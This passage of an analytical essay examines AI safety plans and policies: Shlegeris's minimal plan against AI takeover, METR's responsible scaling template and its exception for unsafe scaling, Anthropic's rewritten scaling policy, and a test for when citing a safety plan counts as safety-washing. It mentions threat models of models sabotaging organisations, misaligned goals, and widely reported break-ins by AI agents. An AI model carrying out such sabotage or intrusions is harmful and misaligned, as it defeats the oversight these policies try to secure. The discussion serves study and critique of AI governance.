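He then asked himself why he had described a plan he considered unacceptable. It was partly a mistake. He had once thought the danger much greater, so 10 to 20 per cent had come to feel low, and he often found himself defending the plan's chances against people more pessimistic than he was. Conversations with Greenblatt and with Beth Barnes of ARC Evals changed his mind. Barnes was working on safety standards for AI companies, and he doubted that a plan like his could meet the standards she wanted. The other reason was that he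 saw his role as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, and thought it was someone else's job to make such situations less likely. As a result, he often did not think about how unacceptable the situation was.

In the preface, Shlegeris was more hopeful about getting companies to be careful than he had been in the talk. He thought that people worried about takeover should perhaps aim for enough coordination to bring its overall chance down to 1 per cent, instead of settling for about 10. Developers could automate research over a decade, instead of the year of explosive growth assumed in the talk, and they could demand much better arguments for a system's safety than the rough tests he had described. But he still expected companies to do something even riskier than his plan, and thought it worth the effort to make sure they did at least what the plan called for.

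The speaker thinks the plan could fail as often as one time in five, so his talk is poor evidence that a developer can go ahead safely. His estimate is a guess, and it assumes that the developer follows the plan. But he published it next to the plan, so a careful reader is unlikely to take his support for the plan as approval of going ahead.

### METR's condition for carrying on

Barnes's organisation, METR, had meanwhile written down what a company should promise. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) is the template that Campos attacked. Christiano supplied much of its content, and Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, helped with the framing and wording. Unlike a minimal plan, it sets out how a company should decide whether to continue, and leaves the choice of particular safeguards largely to the company.

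On this account, a good policy includes the elements of a pause commitment: named danger signs, protections, tests and a readiness to stop. It also gives outsiders ways to check that the company is keeping its word and to criticise any changes to the policy. For some imaginable abilities, such as the power to cause human extinction, METR thought a policy might commit the company to pause indefinitely.

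The organisation recognised that cautious companies might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead, so it allowed an exception. A developer may keep scaling in some circumstances if it believes that the risk from other companies is unacceptably high and has exhausted its other means of preventing that risk, including intensive campaigning for regulation. The developer must keep working with governments towards immediate limits on every developer, itself included. It must also tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is using the exception and that its "scaling is no longer safe". It has to state clearly that the danger is immediate and comes partly from its own systems, and be accountable for the decision.

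The condition in METR's proposal would remove much of the reputational benefit of continuing, because a company cannot easily present itself as the responsible developer while telling officials that its own product endangers the public. This works only if the company adopts the condition and admits when it applies, and the company has a strong incentive to conclude that it does not. Under its present policy, Anthropic would instead publish a comparison with its competitors.

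In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, described three original aims. The first was to make companies hurry with their protections, because falling short of a standard they had publicly associated with safety would embarrass them. The second was to try out practices that lawmakers could later require. If political will was strong, what companies already did would be the floor for regulation, and if it was weak, it might be the best anyone could get. The third was to build agreement about how dangerous AI systems were becoming. A long voluntary pause was never central for him. A reader of the 2023 text could easily have thought otherwise, since it lists readiness to pause among the parts of a good policy and says development is expected to halt where tests reveal dangerous abilities.

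METR also rewrote a paragraph near the beginning of its proposal a month after publication. Readers had worried that people would take the proposal to mean that voluntary policies were a good substitute for regulation, or that conditional pauses were a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could reliably achieve one. The new version says that voluntary commitments will not be enough to contain the risks, and that the policies were designed as a first step for worried companies and were not meant for lawmakers to copy.

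### Whether authors answer for uses they did not intend

None of these authors wanted to help a company look better than it is. A critic can grant that and still hold them partly responsible, with an argument along these lines:

1. The author could foresee that companies would use the plan to excuse scaling.
2. The plan contributes to that use.
3. Clearer conditions on its use would have cost the author little.
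4. The plan's benefits do not outweigh the harm.

Good intentions don't answer the argument, because it is about what an author could foresee. Philosophers who write about scientific research often take this view. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, Heather Douglas calls it negligent to ignore plausible side effects and reckless to notice them and do nothing. John Forge, whose book is reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Responsible Scientist*, likewise holds scientists responsible for foreseen and foreseeable results as well as intended ones.

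Shlegeris's remark about someone else's job could serve as a reply to the whole argument, on the view that technical researchers give technical advice and others look after the politics. Heather Douglas (2003), in *The moral responsibilities of scientists*, rejects the general form of this defence, arguing that the role of scientist adds duties without removing the ones everybody has. Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, uses "scientific isolationism" for the view that scientists may make their decisions without morally weighing the likely uses of the knowledge. Shlegeris did not hold that view. He cited the division of labour to explain why he had overlooked the problem, and he weighed those uses in the same preface. Dividing up the work is reasonable, since a researcher who tried to do everything would do little of it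 well. But only a plan's author can write the warning in it, so he cannot leave that task to others.

By 2025 it was hard to deny that companies could foreseeably use minimal plans as cover. Campos had made the charge in public, METR's readers had noticed within a month how people might misread its proposal, and Shlegeris had included a company that pays lip service to safety in his scenario. The reply is that an author can foresee such misuse only in general terms. Hobbhahn could guess that a company might someday quote him, but not which company or what it would be defending. If that were enough for blame, nobody could publish advice on making a dangerous activity safer. A vague expectation of misuse does seem a poor reason not to publish, but it is a good enough reason to add a warning, since an author can write one without knowing who will misuse the plan.

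The claim that authors contribute to a developer's reputational cover needs evidence that developers have in fact relied on such plans. Even if one has, a defender of the plan can say that the company had plenty of other respectable documents to quote, including its own framework, and would have carried on without it. This resembles the developers' marginal-risk argument and has the same flaw, since withdrawing all the similar plans together might still make a difference. The two cases differ, though, because scaling adds to the danger, while a plan that somebody carries out reduces it. Authors can also contribute without being quoted. If *Ten people on the inside* persuades a worried engineer to stay, the company's safety team looks a little more respectable even if the company never mentions the paper.

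Much depends on whether clearer conditions would have been easy to write, and the critics are strongest on this point. METR's exception takes up two short paragraphs, and the warning Shlegeris wished he had put before his talk is only a few sentences long. Hobbhahn's many disclaimers explain what he thinks, but they don't set out what a company must do if it wants to use his name. He could have based such a condition on his own requests that companies be open about the risk they were running and settle what evidence would make them pause. But he put both requests in his second layer, so a company could do everything he called absolutely required without telling anyone how much danger remained. One reader suggested giving openness and organisational competence a higher priority even in a bare-minimum plan.

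The weaker of two replies is that a condition has no force, since a company can quote the plan and ignore it. But a condition would still give journalists and employees something definite to hold against the company, and would let the author object without seeming to change his mind. The better reply is that strict conditions may put companies off. Karnofsky now says he would soften METR's language about unacceptable and immediate risk, because it assumed that tests would give clearer evidence of when a model becomes dangerous than they have. A company unsure whether its model is dangerous will not readily announce that it is. But this reply applies only to the strictest wording. An author could ask any company that cites the plan in defence of scaling to publish its own estimate of the remaining risk, however uncertain, and to say what would make it stop. This request would take only a paragraph,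 and a company that would adopt the plan only without that paragraph is probably more interested in appearances than in the plan.

The case for minimal plans depends on what companies would do without them. Shlegeris expected companies to do something riskier than his plan, and if he is right, a company that adopts it makes everyone safer. Heather Douglas, in *The Dark Side of Science*, holds scientists responsible for good foreseeable consequences as well as bad ones, so an author deserves credit for any disaster the plan averts. But if Greenblatt's scale is right, and takeover is about ten times as likely with almost no political will as with a great deal, a plan that made people less willing to act could do more harm than its safeguards do good. Nobody knows whether any plan has had that effect, and Shlegeris became more ambitious about coordination after describing his.

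The doctrine of double effect, a principle for actions that do both good and harm, raises a further difficulty. *Gain-of-Function Research* explains that an action with a foreseen bad effect may be permissible if it is not wrong in itself, the person does not intend the harm, the good does not come about by means of the harm, and the good outweighs the harm. Minimal plans easily meet the first two conditions. They may fail the third, because companies adopt safety measures partly for the reputation, as Amodei says of the race to the top, so the good may come about through the credit that critics object to. An author can resolve this by welcoming credit for safeguards that a company really has while trying to prevent credit for being safe, which it has not earned. A condition on citing the plan helps to prevent the unearned credit.

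It also changes what the benefits have to outweigh. In biology, *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* asks researchers to consider whether another approach could bring similar benefits at less risk. One such approach would be to send a minimal plan privately to companies, but then outsiders could not improve it, and having them do so was much of Hobbhahn's purpose. Publishing the same plan with a condition near the top keeps nearly all the benefit. Showing that the plan is better than no plan does not excuse an author who could easily have done that. By this test, Shlegeris's talk fell short until he added the preface, and Hobbhahn's post falls somewhat short because of where he put openness. METR's proposal does best, although it needed a correction and a developer that writes its own policy can still leave the condition out.

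## The developers' case against promising to stop alone

Anthropic left out most of METR's condition when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old policy seemed to oblige the company to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. Under the new one, it may continue as long as it reports on the danger. The company argues that stopping alone could leave the world less safe, and some of its sharpest critics agree that the old promise was unworkable. They object that Anthropic got credit for it in the meantime.

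### The promise before 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections in place, but the next set was far harder. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that people generally took the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once a model could greatly speed up AI research or give serious help to a state's weapons programme. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to get that security in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

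The escape clause applied when a rival was about to cross one of the same lines, but it did not clearly cover a situation in which Anthropic reached one first.

### What moved and what stayed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
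|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither using nor stealing the model makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Help better-resourced teams make new and far deadlier ones | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise lawmakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near RAND's level four |
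| Sabotage an organisation that relies on them heavily | Describe the models' abilities, their tendencies and the monitoring in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Start ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, examine the models' behaviour and get an outside review | Protect the models against leading states and against the company's own insiders, including its chief executive, and argue that they have no dangerous goals |

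The two columns are closest in the first row, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. They are furthest apart in the last row, where it says it cannot guarantee safety alone. According to Williams and Freund, the rewrite changed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future protections and could lower them if competitors did less. It now starts from modest ones and will add stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The company did not weaken any protection it already had, but it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without giving a reason.

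Anthropic has partly replaced the old promise with two new kinds of document. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly more risk, assessing the danger that remains after its safeguards and explaining whether the benefits justify it. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments" and promises to grade itself on.

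One of these goals, set in February, was to match or beat all the outsiders who earn rewards for finding ways around the company's filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was moderately confident that it could do this by January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October, after building an automated system and comparing it with several months of outsiders' results. The early finish may mean that the goal made people work harder, or that it was easier than the company expected. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

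Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately funded team with expert support. Now it must be able to stand in for specialists of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world, which looks harder to meet.

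The first of July's five changes concerns the threshold for automated research, and the other four concern how the company prepares, shares, redacts and reviews its Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines doubling the rate of progress as making two ordinary years' worth of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective gain is ninefold, and a year at double the pace would give a gain of nine times nine, or 81. Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools sped up its research enormously but other things slowed it down, so that the overall pace stayed the same. This suits a threshold meant to catch runaway progress, but it also means that a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold.

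As of version 3.4, Anthropic must delay its work only when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Both cases require strong or clear evidence about other companies. Anthropic has no duty to delay if it doesn't know whether either case applies, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know.

### Karnofsky's argument about effort

Karnofsky's reasons would count against the old promise even if Anthropic had no competitors. He judges a policy mainly by how much useful safety work it gets a company to do. His best example is the filters that stop people from getting around Claude's refusal to help with biological weapons. Researchers worked on the filters largely because the policy required them, and running them took the cooperation of many departments with other priorities. He doubts this would have happened without a public goal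 that everyone knew the leadership supported.

Karnofsky found the results for security more mixed. The policy led the company to hire more security staff, but it also concentrated their work on protecting model weights, perhaps drawing effort away from many duller improvements. The next level of security was so far out of reach that people could only try approaches unlikely to succeed, or keep making gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, much as a runner goes faster chasing a personal record than the world record.

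This account comes from Karnofsky, who helped run the policy, and he is unsure whether the filters deserved all the effort they got. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that a determined person could probably still defeat the safeguards of almost any model in about ten hours, which would barely delay anyone serious about building a biological weapon. Habryka had spent only about five hours thinking about the question, and he acknowledged that there might be progress he didn't know of. If he is right, the policy did prompt the work on filters, but they protect less than Karnofsky suggests.

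Karnofsky also argues that developers may spend a long time in a "grey zone", where they can't show that their models are safe and nobody can show that they are dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological misuse was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The old policy would have made Anthropic stop on entering the grey zone, but he expects governments to act only once somebody can show that the models are dangerous.

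The width of that zone depends partly on who has the burden of proof. A nuclear regulator requires the operator to show that a reactor won't melt down, rather than waiting for proof that it will. Karnofsky knows this, and says he misjudged how far policymakers would treat AI the same way. Anthropic's recommendations place the burden on the developer, who must make a strong argument for safety. So the company endorses the strict rule if the whole industry has to follow it, but declines to follow all of it alone.

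### Whether the old thresholds distorted judgement

Karnofsky also says that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and that he felt enormous pressure to find that the models fell short of those thresholds or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

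The company's notes from the time fit his account. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Reaching that threshold would have required a written case about the risk of misaligned goals. Anthropic added that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was getting harder and depended on subjective judgement. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the threshold. Critics could fairly say that Anthropic removed it as its models came close to it. But the company had chosen to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it did not use its finding to avoid the subject.

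If heavy penalties made Anthropic reluctant to admit that it had crossed a threshold, it should have become more willing to once they were gone. The first real chance to check this came in November. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company wrote in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on any model it already had. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

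Karnofsky writes that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the corresponding line would have required a pause or slowdown. Under the new one, the company must do the work listed in the last row of the table. The admission is what we would expect if his argument is right, but there are other explanations. Progress may have become too fast to deny. The admission also appeared in a prospectus, and a company that leaves an important fact out of a prospectus risks lawsuits from investors.

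An outside review suggests that some of the reluctance remained after the penalty was gone. METR examined part of Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

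Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but he thought it was the right decision because the details could have served as a roadmap for others. His reason is a good one, but the redactions weaken the reports that were supposed to make up for the lost promise. METR was at least able to publish its own conclusion and disclose that the redactions mattered.

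### Risk reduction per unit of business pain

Karnofsky wants safety policies to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain", though he says he does not value business goals for their own sake. He worries that staff who find a rule unreasonable will follow its wording and ignore its purpose, that safety researchers will spend their time on compliance, and that burdensome rules with small benefits will turn people against safety in general.

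This is a sensible way to decide which measure to adopt first, but a company cannot use it to judge when the remaining risk is too high to go on, which the old promise was meant to settle. A company could always choose the least burdensome effective measure and still end up running an enormous risk. Karnofsky is less troubled by this than his critics because he doubts that the world faces a choice between dramatically better safety and near-certain disaster. If every small improvement lowers the risk a little, it makes sense to adopt the least burdensome ones. Someone who thinks that half-measures will all fail together has much more reason to insist on a limit that the company will not exceed.

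### Whether a lone pause would leave the world less safe

Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made the same argument more briefly in his remark to TIME about competitors "blazing ahead".

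It comes down to a comparison. Stopping alone removes the risk from the company's own systems, which we can call *c*. It may add a risk *i*, because the rest of the industry becomes less careful without the company's example and research. There is also some probability *p* that the pause leads governments or rivals to act together, which would remove a much larger risk *G*. Stopping alone makes the world less safe only if

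*i* > *c* + *pG*.

In a made-up example where the company's own systems add half a percentage point of risk and a pause has a 5 per cent chance of removing 10 points, continuing is safer only if losing the company's good influence would add more than one point. Anthropic needs to show that its own systems add little risk, that the expected reduction in risk from a pause is small, and that its influence is considerable.

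The claim that rivals would continue bears mostly on *c*. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a lone pause as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back. At the time of the rewrite, the company admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so the argument began as a forecast. OpenAI's experience since then gives the forecast some support. Its leaders complained that pausing had hurt its competitive position, which suggests that its rivals did not pause with it.

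But even if rivals continue, a company that pauses removes the risk of losing control of its own system. Much of that risk comes from automated AI research, where Anthropic's own promises fall furthest short of its recommendations. In November, outside reviewers estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company in that position can hardly assume that its own contribution to the risk is small.

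The best evidence for the claim that a careful company at the frontier makes the others more careful is how quickly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and then lawmakers adopted the idea of a safety framework. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei adds that this influence is stronger when the company is ahead, but he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's lead therefore gives its example more influence but also makes the race more dangerous. Amodei offers the company's record as evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, but he measures neither.

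The size of the loss also depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that stopped for years while it built defences against foreign intelligence services would probably lose its place at the frontier and its influence. If it stops for only six weeks, as Anthropic said in November that it would, it keeps nearly all its researchers, customers and standing. Anthropic's argument is convincing against the open-ended pause that the old policy might have demanded, but it gives little reason to reject short delays or a promise to make one.

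Karnofsky expected that a lone pause in the political climate of early 2026 would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thinks a company near the front of a race is the most credible one to propose a draw. But Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. They expect a much weaker reaction to a report that concludes the risk is unacceptable and then defends going ahead.

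The events of that autumn do not settle this. The White House accord came within weeks of OpenAI's pauses, but it also followed widely reported break-ins by AI agents, which were probably more alarming than any pause. In Karnofsky's terms, the break-ins moved the debate partly out of the grey zone. A company that pauses after a visible accident is easier to believe than one that pauses because it can no longer prove that its models are safe. The accord was also voluntary and fell far short of the binding limits that would make *G* large.

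Karnofsky thinks a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, and has written privately about which ones, but he doubts anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a promise. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to reach powerful AI first. But he now says the industry must slow down, and he proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI may improve itself. This proposal partly meets an objection Williams and Freund raised in March, that a company which blames a collective problem should push harder for rules that bind everyone.

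### What became of METR's condition

Karnofsky helped write METR's 2023 proposal, which allowed a developer under pressure from reckless rivals to keep scaling if it told its staff, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began pressing for its new policy the following month and led the work on it. When he defended the policy, he quoted METR's exception in full, using a text he had helped write to support his employer's decision.

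Karnofsky quotes METR to show that the idea never required responsible companies to slow down while others would not. The text supports him on that point. But METR allowed the company to continue only if it made the admission, in the strong language that Karnofsky now wants to soften.

Anthropic had already softened the admission before he led the rewrite. Under version 2, if the company lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and make a serious effort to persuade the American government to regulate. Version 3 keeps some of this. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, the report it owes must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. The board and the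 Trust must approve any report that leans heavily on marginal risk, a requirement stricter than anything in METR's exception.

The developer no longer has to tell the authorities directly that its scaling is unsafe, or to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger before it continues. Both changes make the admission less awkward for the company. Hardly anyone will notice if a company writes in a long technical report that the absolute risk is significant, but telling a government that its own product is unsafe would immediately raise the question of why it is still making it.

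Karnofsky's best defence is his argument about the grey zone, in which a company knows only that it can't rule the danger out. But a policy could still require the company to tell officials that. This admission would be less dramatic than the one METR had in mind, and easier to make honestly. Karnofsky would still have companies be honest in their Risk Reports, but he does not explain why dropping the stronger wording also meant dropping the duty to tell the authorities.

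### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky says he always expected the policy to change. He says he already believed in 2023, while promoting such policies, that no company could protect its weights from the most capable states if very powerful AI arrived soon. He thought it was worth agreeing that such protection was desirable and working something out later. He did not foresee that people would treat the policies as hard promises.

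Habryka agrees that Karnofsky was consistent, but is angry with the rest of the company. He remembers staff telling him they were ready to pause if they could not withstand state-backed hackers. When he said this was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it, they told him he did not understand security. His prediction was correct. Some evidence for his account is public. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic had evidently not read it. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger maintained that he had only said where the lines were, not that they would never move.

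Hubinger's distinction is accurate, since the policy always allowed for revision. But people who are told that a company will pause at a clearly marked line do not usually assume that it may move the line. Such assurances helped Anthropic recruit people and calm its critics. Whatever the merits of the new policy, the company owed both groups a plainer warning that the line could change.

Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy and should answer for having made it. One blogger who has followed the company closely takes much the same view. The blogger thanked Anthropic for admitting the change before the old rules came into force, but concluded that its policy now contains only statements of intent and no real commitments. That goes a little too far, because Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and publish its reports, but it fairly describes what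 would happen if those measures proved inadequate. The blogger promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI takeover for many years, said that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. He asks people to judge such promises by how they end, and to stop being surprised each time a cynical forecast comes true. The pause commitment ended as he expected, but the filters against biological weapons exist largely because a company had publicly promised to build them. The record supports a narrower cynicism than his, in which companies revise promises that would make them stop development but keep less demanding ones.

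Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it, mainly because of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. The lost promise upset them less than it did others because they had always doubted that Anthropic would keep it. But they thought the company could have promised more without putting itself at a serious disadvantage. For example, it could have guaranteed a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability. Neither would have meant stopping alone, and outsiders could have checked whether the company kept its word.

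## When citing a safety plan counts as safety-washing

The dispute over Anthropic's old promise is partly about whether a company can mislead people without writing anything false. Citing a minimal plan raises the same question. Writers on safety-washing, and on the older practices of greenwashing and ethics washing, disagree about the answer, mainly because they disagree about whether the company has to intend to mislead.

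### Safety-washing and its relatives

The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the word "greenwashing" after hotels began asking guests to reuse their towels to help the planet. He concluded that the hotels often just wanted higher profits. His complaint was about motive, since a notice about saving water can be accurate even if the hotel only wants to cut its laundry costs.

Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022), a post on the LessWrong forum, applied the idea of greenwashing to AI. As work on preventing misalignment attracted more money and attention, Scholl expected more people to present their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were. His main comparison was a two-acre butterfly reserve that the oil company Chevron spends little to maintain and many millions to advertise, though he did not fully trust the book he got this from. He also thought that the hotel notices probably did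 the environment a little good, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely cared. So on his account safety-washing can be sincere and can have good effects. A reader of the post remembered hearing the word among people working on AI ethics in 2018, so Scholl may not have been the first to use it.

Six months later another forum writer defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when it isn't. One example was a company that shows off its safety team to the press but gives the team little power. Under this definition, a company could safety-wash by publicising real precautions in a way that misleads people about how much it cares about safety. The writer mostly had deliberate overstatement in mind, but the definition also covers companies that mislead people by accident.

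Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word more narrowly, for presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. To measure how easily this can happen, they combined each of 26 chat models' results on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. Then they compared how the models ranked on that score with how they ranked on tests that supposedly measure safety. One of these, MT-Bench, is a common measure of alignment that rewards the kind of answers people prefer. Its correlation with the capability score was 79 per cent. The ability tests correlate with one another at only about 68 per cent on average, so a higher MT-Bench score mostly means a more capable model.

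A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its alignment score rise and announce progress on safety in good faith. Ren and colleagues describe capability gains as "misrepresented" and, elsewhere, techniques as "misconstrued", which allows for both dishonesty and error. They also point out that any list of precautions has a weakness, because a developer would take some of them anyway. A company that already tests its models thoroughly to please its customers can meet the testing requirement in a minimal plan without doing anything extra for safety.

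The best-known definition of greenwashing does not require intent either. Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, define it as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about that performance. Under this definition, a poor performer that keeps quiet is not greenwashing, but a company can start greenwashing by advertising more or by letting its performance slip while its advertisements stay the same. Delmas and Burbano trace greenwashing mainly to weak regulation, but they also list causes that involve no plan to deceive, such as optimism and poor communication inside the company. Burbano later told Columbia Business School that managers who are rewarded for how much they communicate about the environment may tick boxes without looking into what is going on.

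Other scholars say greenwashing requires intent. Bowen observed in *After greenwashing* (2014) that academics had recently narrowed their definition toward deliberate conduct. Thomas Koch and his co-authors reviewed the research on greenwashing and found no consensus on what the word means.

Ethics washing is more political. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, describes a debate in which people use "ethics" to argue for deregulation, self-regulation or hands-off government, and in which the word increasingly stands for shallow appearances of good behaviour. A company could use the word this way to keep regulators away without saying anything false about its product. Some writers on technology ethics also describe companies shopping for whichever principles limit them least. A developer could choose among minimal safety plans in the same way and quote each one accurately.

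### A test for citations

These definitions suggest four questions to ask when a developer cites a safety plan.

1. Does the developer use the plan to reassure somebody?
2. Does the reassurance go further than its practice, or the remaining risk, can justify?
3. Does it leave out conditions or warnings that the plan's author attached?
4. Does it stand to gain?

Citing a safety plan is safety-washing if the citation reassures people, overstates the case and benefits the developer. A company can do this even while repeating all of the author's caveats, because it can still lie about what it has done. But if the company has carried out the plan, a claim that overstates the case usually does so by leaving out those caveats.

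The question about conditions applies only to claims that borrow someone else's authority. Delmas and Burbano give the example of Energy Star, a label backed by the American government. It certified many of LG's refrigerators as efficient, but ten models had wrong energy measurements on their labels and did not meet the standard. Shoppers trusted the label because it came with conditions. A respected researcher's name on a safety plan works similarly, except that no official body checks whether the company has met the researcher's conditions.

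A company can also overstate its case by comparison. The marketing firm TerraChoice included the "lesser of two evils" in its list of "seven sins of greenwashing". This is a claim that may be true within a category of products but distracts from the harm the whole category does. Organic cigarettes are the usual example. A developer that cites its small marginal risk without mentioning the total risk does something very similar.

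Whether a company gains from citing a safety plan rarely settles whether the citation is safety-washing, since almost any favourable claim benefits the company that makes it. Looking at what companies stand to gain is more useful for finding where claims need checking. According to Delmas and Burbano, American funds that invested with social criteria grew from $639 billion in 1995 to $3.07 trillion in 2010, and companies began to talk more about the environment to win some of that money.

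The test does not depend on whether the developer meant to mislead, because outsiders can rarely find out and the listener is equally misled either way. A large company also doesn't have a single intent. Its safety researchers may know exactly what a plan's author warned about, while a press officer who has never read the plan cuts the warning to save space.

People disagree about whether safety-washing has to be deliberate. In one forum argument, a participant applied "safetywashing" to safety research at AI companies that was skewed by the company's interests, perhaps without the researchers noticing. Another was astonished that anyone used the word that way, and a third suggested "safetywishing" for the accidental kind. Those defending the first participant's usage replied that people are responsible for the cover they provide even if they have deceived themselves, as they would be if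 they did safety research for a tobacco company.

Once it is clear that a citation misleads, the company's intent affects how much blame it deserves and how far to trust its later statements. The best evidence of intent is usually how the company responds when someone points out the problem. An honest company that has left out a warning can restore it the same day. If a company repeats the shortened version after the plan's author has complained, carelessness is no longer a good explanation.

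### Five invented cases

The table applies the test to five imaginary developers. The third and fifth columns are the easiest to dispute.

| What the developer does | Reassures? | Overstates? | Omits conditions? | Gains? | Safety-washing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts every measure, but omits that the author meant the plan for dire circumstances | Yes | Yes, about the remaining risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
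| Cites the plan and adopts nothing | Yes | Yes, about its practice | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Says the risk is unacceptable and proceeds | No | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| Sincerely overrates the plan | Yes | Yes, if the author is right | Perhaps | Yes | Only if it hides the disagreement |
| Stays silent while an investor cites the plan | No | No | No | Yes | Not by the developer |

A developer that adopts every part of a safety plan is the hardest to judge, because it deserves credit. Suppose it truthfully announces that it has carried out a leading independent researcher's plan in full, and the world is safer as a result. Most people would still take the announcement to mean that the danger is now small. They would be badly wrong if the researcher had put the remaining chance of AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent, as Shlegeris did for his plan. The developer could answer a charge of safety-washing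 by adding the researcher's warning about the remaining risk.

A developer that cites a plan but adopts none of it is safety-washing if it implies that it is following the plan. A developer that says only that the plan is interesting and that it has not decided what to do is not safety-washing, because it has reassured nobody. A developer can also start safety-washing without publishing anything new. If it carried out the plan for a year, then cut the budget and left the old web page up, it would be safety-washing by Delmas and Burbano's definition once its practice slipped.

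The developer that calls the risk unacceptable and goes ahead may be doing something far worse than the others. Under METR's 2023 proposal, a company that kept scaling because of its rivals would have been in roughly this position. But the company has publicly admitted the worst thing about itself, so "reckless" describes it better than "safety-washing". It may earn some trust by being frank, which is fair as long as the admission reaches the same people as the rest of its publicity. If the admission stays in a technical report while the chief executive tells customers that no company is more careful, "safety-washing" does apply.

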